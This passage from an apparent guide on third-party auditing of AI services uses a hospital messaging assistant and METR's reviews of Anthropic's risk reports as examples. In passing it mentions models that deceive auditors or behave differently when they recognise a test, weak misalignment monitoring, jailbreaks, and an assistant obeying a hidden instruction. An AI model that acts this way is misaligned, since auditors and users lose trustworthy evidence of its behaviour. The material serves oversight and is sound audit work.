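| AAL-4 | The same range, verified continuously and well enough to rule out materially significant deception | Later pilots |

In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Deception is hard to rule out because an auditor who tests a model through a laboratory's interface can't tell from the replies alone whether it is the model the laboratory's customers use. Even if it is, she may not know what other models the laboratory is running. To check that, she would need trustworthy records of what the laboratory's computers were doing, but the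 laboratory keeps those records.

The recommendations therefore depend on what auditors can do now as well as on how dangerous the models are. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might well warrant an AAL-4 audit today, but nobody can perform one. A laboratory that reaches AAL-2 will have met Brundage and colleagues' near-term recommendation but may still not have had enough scrutiny.

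### Whether the levels fit an application company

Brundage and colleagues designed the scale for frontier developers, but the idea behind it also applies to the company that sells the hospital's assistant. At roughly AAL-1, an assessor would test the assistant for a few weeks and read the documents the company gave her. At roughly AAL-2, she would choose the logs herself, interview engineers, and look at how managers decide which faults to fix before a release.

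A single level for the whole company would be misleading, though, because its assessor might have excellent access to the application and none to the laboratory's model. If the company advertised an "AAL-2 audit", a hospital could reasonably but wrongly assume someone had examined the model that closely too. It would be better to give a level for each conclusion. Poor access to the laboratory lowers confidence that the assistant's medical advice is safe, because that depends on the model. It might not lower confidence that the assistant opens the right record, if the platform takes the patient's identity from the portal login.

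Deception may be easier to rule out at this end of the supply chain. The hospital keeps its own list of the records the assistant opens, and the application company can't edit it. If the company gave the assessor a version of the assistant made to behave more carefully than usual, she could compare its behaviour with the hospital's list for ordinary days. A laboratory's auditor rarely has an independent record like this.

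A company with 20 employees can't host a team of auditors all year, and a message assistant doesn't justify the cost. The company could instead ask for a high level of assurance about the two or three failures that would hurt patients most, and accept a lower level for the rest.

### What each kind of access allows

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, describes a range of access to models. With *black-box* access, an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. *Grey-box* access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, such as the scores it gives to possible next words. *White-box* access covers the weights, architecture, training data and development documents.

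These terms describe access to a model. An assessor of a whole service also needs to see how people run it:

| Access | What the assessor could do in the example | What she could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send the assistant 1,200 hostile messages | How this version handled these messages |
| Internal records | Compare a year of record lookups with the senders | Whether the lookup worked throughout the year |
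| Model internals | Look for what made the model obey a hidden instruction | A possible cause, and other inputs worth testing |
| Staff interviews | Ask who chose phone numbers, and why | Where to look for evidence |

An assessor who sees only a model's outputs can more easily show that the model can do something than that it can't. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, mostly through the API that customers use. METR had hoped to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, but the model did too well, and METR wrote that it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on earlier trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

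An assessor with access to the weights could train a copy of the model to stop refusing requests, which can expose abilities that ordinary testing misses. But white-box access to the laboratory's model would not expose the shared-phone fault. The platform's settings and a week of logs would be more useful for finding it.

Interviews are weak evidence on their own, but they can change what the assessor asks for. An engineer might mention that a small model sorts messages before they reach the main model. The assessor can then ask for the small model's records, which she would not have known to request from the inventory alone.

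Even when assessors have good access, a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as one limitation of its own assessment.

### The security cost of letting assessors in

Outside access creates risks of its own. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, consulted 39 experts and sorted the risks of outside evaluation into seven categories:

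- model theft
- capability reconstruction
- model manipulation
- jailbreaks and other ways around safety measures
- accidental exposure
- credential compromise
- access persistence

Some of these risks exist even when the assessor is honest. An assessor might leave a laptop on a train or have her password stolen. Access persistence, where an assessor's account still works months after the audit because nobody closed it, is probably common.

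Hurel and colleagues rate these risks separately for six types of access, including queries, model internals, training data and computing infrastructure. They assign technical, procedural and contractual safeguards to the developer, the evaluator or both. The safeguards follow ordinary security principles, such as giving people the least access they need, ending it on a fixed date, and assuming that somebody will eventually break in.

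Their paper covers only closed frontier models, but the hospital can use most of these principles. It could give the assessor an account that opens the records of invented patients, expires on the last day of testing and works only from a hospital computer. When she needs real conversations, she could read them on site and take away only counts and redacted extracts. The doctor who rechecks replies needs the patients' records but not their addresses.

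Some confidentiality safeguards make an audit worse. The Illinois Act, for example, allows a company to forbid an assessor from copying anything. In that case, the company could keep a sealed copy of everything the assessor read, which the assessor or a regulator could open in a dispute. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having AI systems summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share. That could help, but the assessor would have to check whether the summary had left out a fault.

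A company may have good security reasons to control an assessor's access, but it may also use security as an excuse to refuse access. An assessor can often find out which by proposing a safer arrangement. For example, a company that won't email its incident reports but will show them in a locked room is probably worried about leaks. If it also refuses the locked room, the assessor should record the refusal in the report.

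### Confirming the company's work or testing independently

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes *confirmation*, in which an assessor checks the developer's own assessment, from *robustness* assessments, in which the assessor applies her own methods. It also describes *supplementation*, in which outsiders provide the developer with expertise or extra labor. A specialist hired for supplementation is helping to produce the company's assessment, so she shouldn't later present herself as its independent judge.

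Confirmation can take several forms, and they catch different mistakes. Suppose the application company ran 3,000 test conversations through the assistant, found no wrong records, and concluded that appointment replies are safe to send without a nurse. If every invented patient had a different phone number, the test would not show whether the assistant mixes up patients who share one.

In *replication*, the assessor reruns the 3,000 conversations. She might find that the scoring software counted some wrong records as right, or that the result changes when patients phrase things slightly differently. But if the company ran its test properly, she will get the same clean result and miss the shared phones.

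In a *methodology review*, the assessor asks whether the test measures what the company says it measures. She might notice the unique phone numbers in ten minutes, without sending a message, but she would miss a bug in the scoring software because she hasn't run anything.

In a *holistic review*, she follows the argument from the evidence to the decision. The weak step here is concluding that no nurse is needed because there were no wrong records in this test. A reply can come from the right record and still give the wrong date. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this kind of review relies on documents, which describe how a safeguard should work and may not match how it actually works.

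A robustness assessment would start from the risk. The assessor would write her own test messages as if from families, carers and people with second-hand phone numbers, and would probably find the fault. She might also spend three days on something the company had already tested well. Confirmation is often the better use of a short visit, but a report that contains only confirmation should make that clear on its first page, because readers tend to assume that an outside assessor ran her own tests.

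### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 is probably the fullest public example of how access affects what an assessor can conclude. It began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

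Two reviews in spring 2026 followed a similar pattern. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, Anthropic again shared an unredacted report. METR thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, on the risk of AI automating research, did not adequately support its conclusion. In both cases METR then reviewed a revised version and published an appendix on how its reviews of the two versions differed, so readers could see what had changed. In many audits, readers can't see this step because the company corrects its draft before anyone else reads it.

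The terms of METR's later work varied a good deal:

| Published | Question | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | How well could Claude Mythos 5.1 do AI research? | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and 10 business days of testing | Could review and edit it |
| 20 October | Was the risk from misaligned models low? | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it |
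| 5 November | How much was AI speeding up research at Anthropic? | Internal data and about 15 interviews, over 11 weeks | Could redact non-public information |

METR (2026) drafted the summary of the September evaluation and approved the final text after Anthropic edited it. METR took no payment. Even so, an assessor of the hospital's assistant shouldn't accept the same editing terms, because readers can't tell whether an edit corrected a number or softened a sentence.

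*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. A *misaligned* model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

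Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

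An assessor can agree with a conclusion while rejecting much of the evidence for it. That agreement lasts only as long as the assessor's own reasons for it hold. METR's agreement covers models with roughly the abilities they had in July, so quoting only "METR agreed that the risk was low" leaves out the condition it depends on.

METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR again took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the data analysis.

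METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on a composite of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the team wasn't unanimous about the overall estimate. METR worked from records and interviews; it didn't try the unreleased models and hadn't asked to.

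The accompanying review of Anthropic's August report on the same subject shows the value of access. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was accurate, but readers could have taken it to mean 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

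### How these reviews differ from an audit

Unlike an auditor, METR mostly had no fixed requirements to check its evidence against. In October it judged whether an argument was convincing, and in November it estimated a quantity that has no pass mark. Its review of the August report came closest to an audit, because there METR compared the models with a threshold. But Anthropic had set the threshold, and METR could say only that crossing it was plausible.

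Neither of the accountants' levels quite fits this work. The November access seems to go beyond AAL-1, but METR studied only one question, and AAL-2 calls for a broader review of the company's risks. METR's own range of 1.3 to 3 is the best guide to how much to trust the estimate.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that auditing is the right aim yet for the risk of people losing control of AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about this risk are too vague to verify and that there are no settled methods for measuring it. She would rather outsiders investigate as scientists do, by forming hypotheses, looking for evidence and publishing it.

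Her argument is persuasive for that risk, but it doesn't apply to most of what the hospital needs to know. An assessor can check whether the assistant opened the sender's record, and the contract can limit how often it opens the wrong one. Her argument applies better to the laboratory's general claims that its model is safe. The hospital would learn more from a good investigation of those claims than from a certificate that the laboratory had followed its own policy.

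### Redaction and publication

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its November conclusions. It said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It told readers they would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

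Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If the redacted pages explained how to double the pace of AI research, publishing them could worsen the problem METR was measuring. But the redactions also protect Anthropic commercially, and an outsider can't tell how much of the missing evidence was dangerous rather than just commercially valuable.

Cotra gives several reasons to publish as much evidence as possible. Companies could copy safety methods that work elsewhere, and outside scientists could bring different incentives to the discussion. Readers could also judge how careful the evaluator was. If METR published only a verdict, a careless evaluator's report would look much like a careful one's, and companies could get away with hiring the friendliest evaluator.

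As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the public a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to the board, executives and sometimes regulators. This works if some reader of the full report has both the expertise to see a problem and the power to act on it, but a board might have the power without the expertise.

METR's redaction statements are a good model for ordinary audits because METR discloses in them whether the company removed anything and whether a conclusion depended on it. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies covered (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can give that report's reasoning more weight than the reasoning in a report missing most of its best evidence.

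A company's veto over publication is worse than redaction because readers can't tell whether it has been used. Even if the company has never blocked a review, someone who reads ten favourable ones can't know whether there was an eleventh. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that in October the company began giving a METR team access much like an employee's. Six METR staff now have company equipment and desks, though Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

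For the hospital's assistant, the assessor could leave the wording of successful attacks out of any public copy of the report until the application company has fixed the fault. The hospital's copy should include that wording because the hospital needs it to retest the fix. Both copies should omit patients' names and include the number of wrong records, the versions tested and the limits of the work, which a buyer needs and which help an attacker little. The application company should be able to correct factual errors in the draft, and its comments should appear in an appendix.

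### What the report should contain

A report on the assistant might contain the following:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Versions 3 and 4 of the assistant, January to December 2026. The laboratory's training data is excluded |
| Criteria | The hospital's contract, including a limit of one wrong record in 1,000 conversations |
| Access and work | Complete logs, 14 interviews, 3,000 sampled conversations and 1,200 attacks. No access to the model's internals |
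| Exceptions | 45 wrong records in the 3,000 conversations, all from shared phones |
| Opinion | Reasonable assurance that the controls worked, except for patient lookup |
| Limits | The conclusions on medical advice end when the laboratory replaces the model |
| Redactions | The public version omits the wording of attacks. No conclusion depends on it |
| Repair status | A list of findings, with an owner and a date for each |

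The opinion in this example is *qualified*, meaning favourable except for a stated problem. If the faults were too serious and widespread to treat as an exception, the assessor should give an *adverse* opinion. If the company had refused to hand over its logs, she might have to *disclaim* an opinion, meaning state that she couldn't get enough evidence to form one. The hospital should be wary of an assessor who responds to a refusal by quietly dropping the subject from the scope.

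Assessors could reasonably disagree about whether 45 wrong records call for a qualified or an adverse opinion. The error rate is far above the contract's limit, and a hospital might reasonably think that an assistant that opens the wrong records has failed at its main job. The report should therefore state the exception with its numbers, so that readers can decide whether they agree with the opinion.

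The entry for limits follows Brundage and colleagues' recommendation that findings come with explicit conditions and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. Most reports have a date but no such conditions, so a sales team can keep quoting them long after the model has changed.

### Repairs under A&A-06

A&A-06 in the AI Controls Matrix calls for a risk-based plan to correct audit findings, and for reports on its progress to the people concerned. An owner, a date and a status are easy to fill in. The hard part is deciding what counts as repaired:

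| Finding | Owner | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared phones open the wrong record | Application company | Repaired and retested | The assessor sent 200 messages from shared phones and found no wrong records |
| The assistant's token can cancel scans | Platform company | Reported as repaired | An email from the platform company |
| Nurses approved unsafe replies | Hospital | Open, due 28 February | None yet |
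| Nobody has tested whether the laboratory deletes messages | No owner yet | Open, no date | None yet |

Only the assessor's retest can show that the first two repairs worked, though many companies would already mark those findings "closed". An assessor could check the token in a few minutes by trying to cancel an invented patient's scan. The last finding is the most likely to recur next year because no one is responsible for carrying out the plan.

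A company can reasonably leave a fault unrepaired if the repair would be expensive and the harm is slight, but a named manager should sign the decision, give a reason and set a date to reconsider it. The hospital should have a say whenever its patients bear the risk.

A repair also doesn't change what happened earlier in the year. If the application company switched to patient numbers on 10 December, the lookup was still faulty for more than 11 months. The company may ask the assessor to remove the exception from the report because the problem is fixed. She should keep it and note the repair beside it, because the hospital still has to find the patients whose records the assistant opened by mistake and decide what to tell them.
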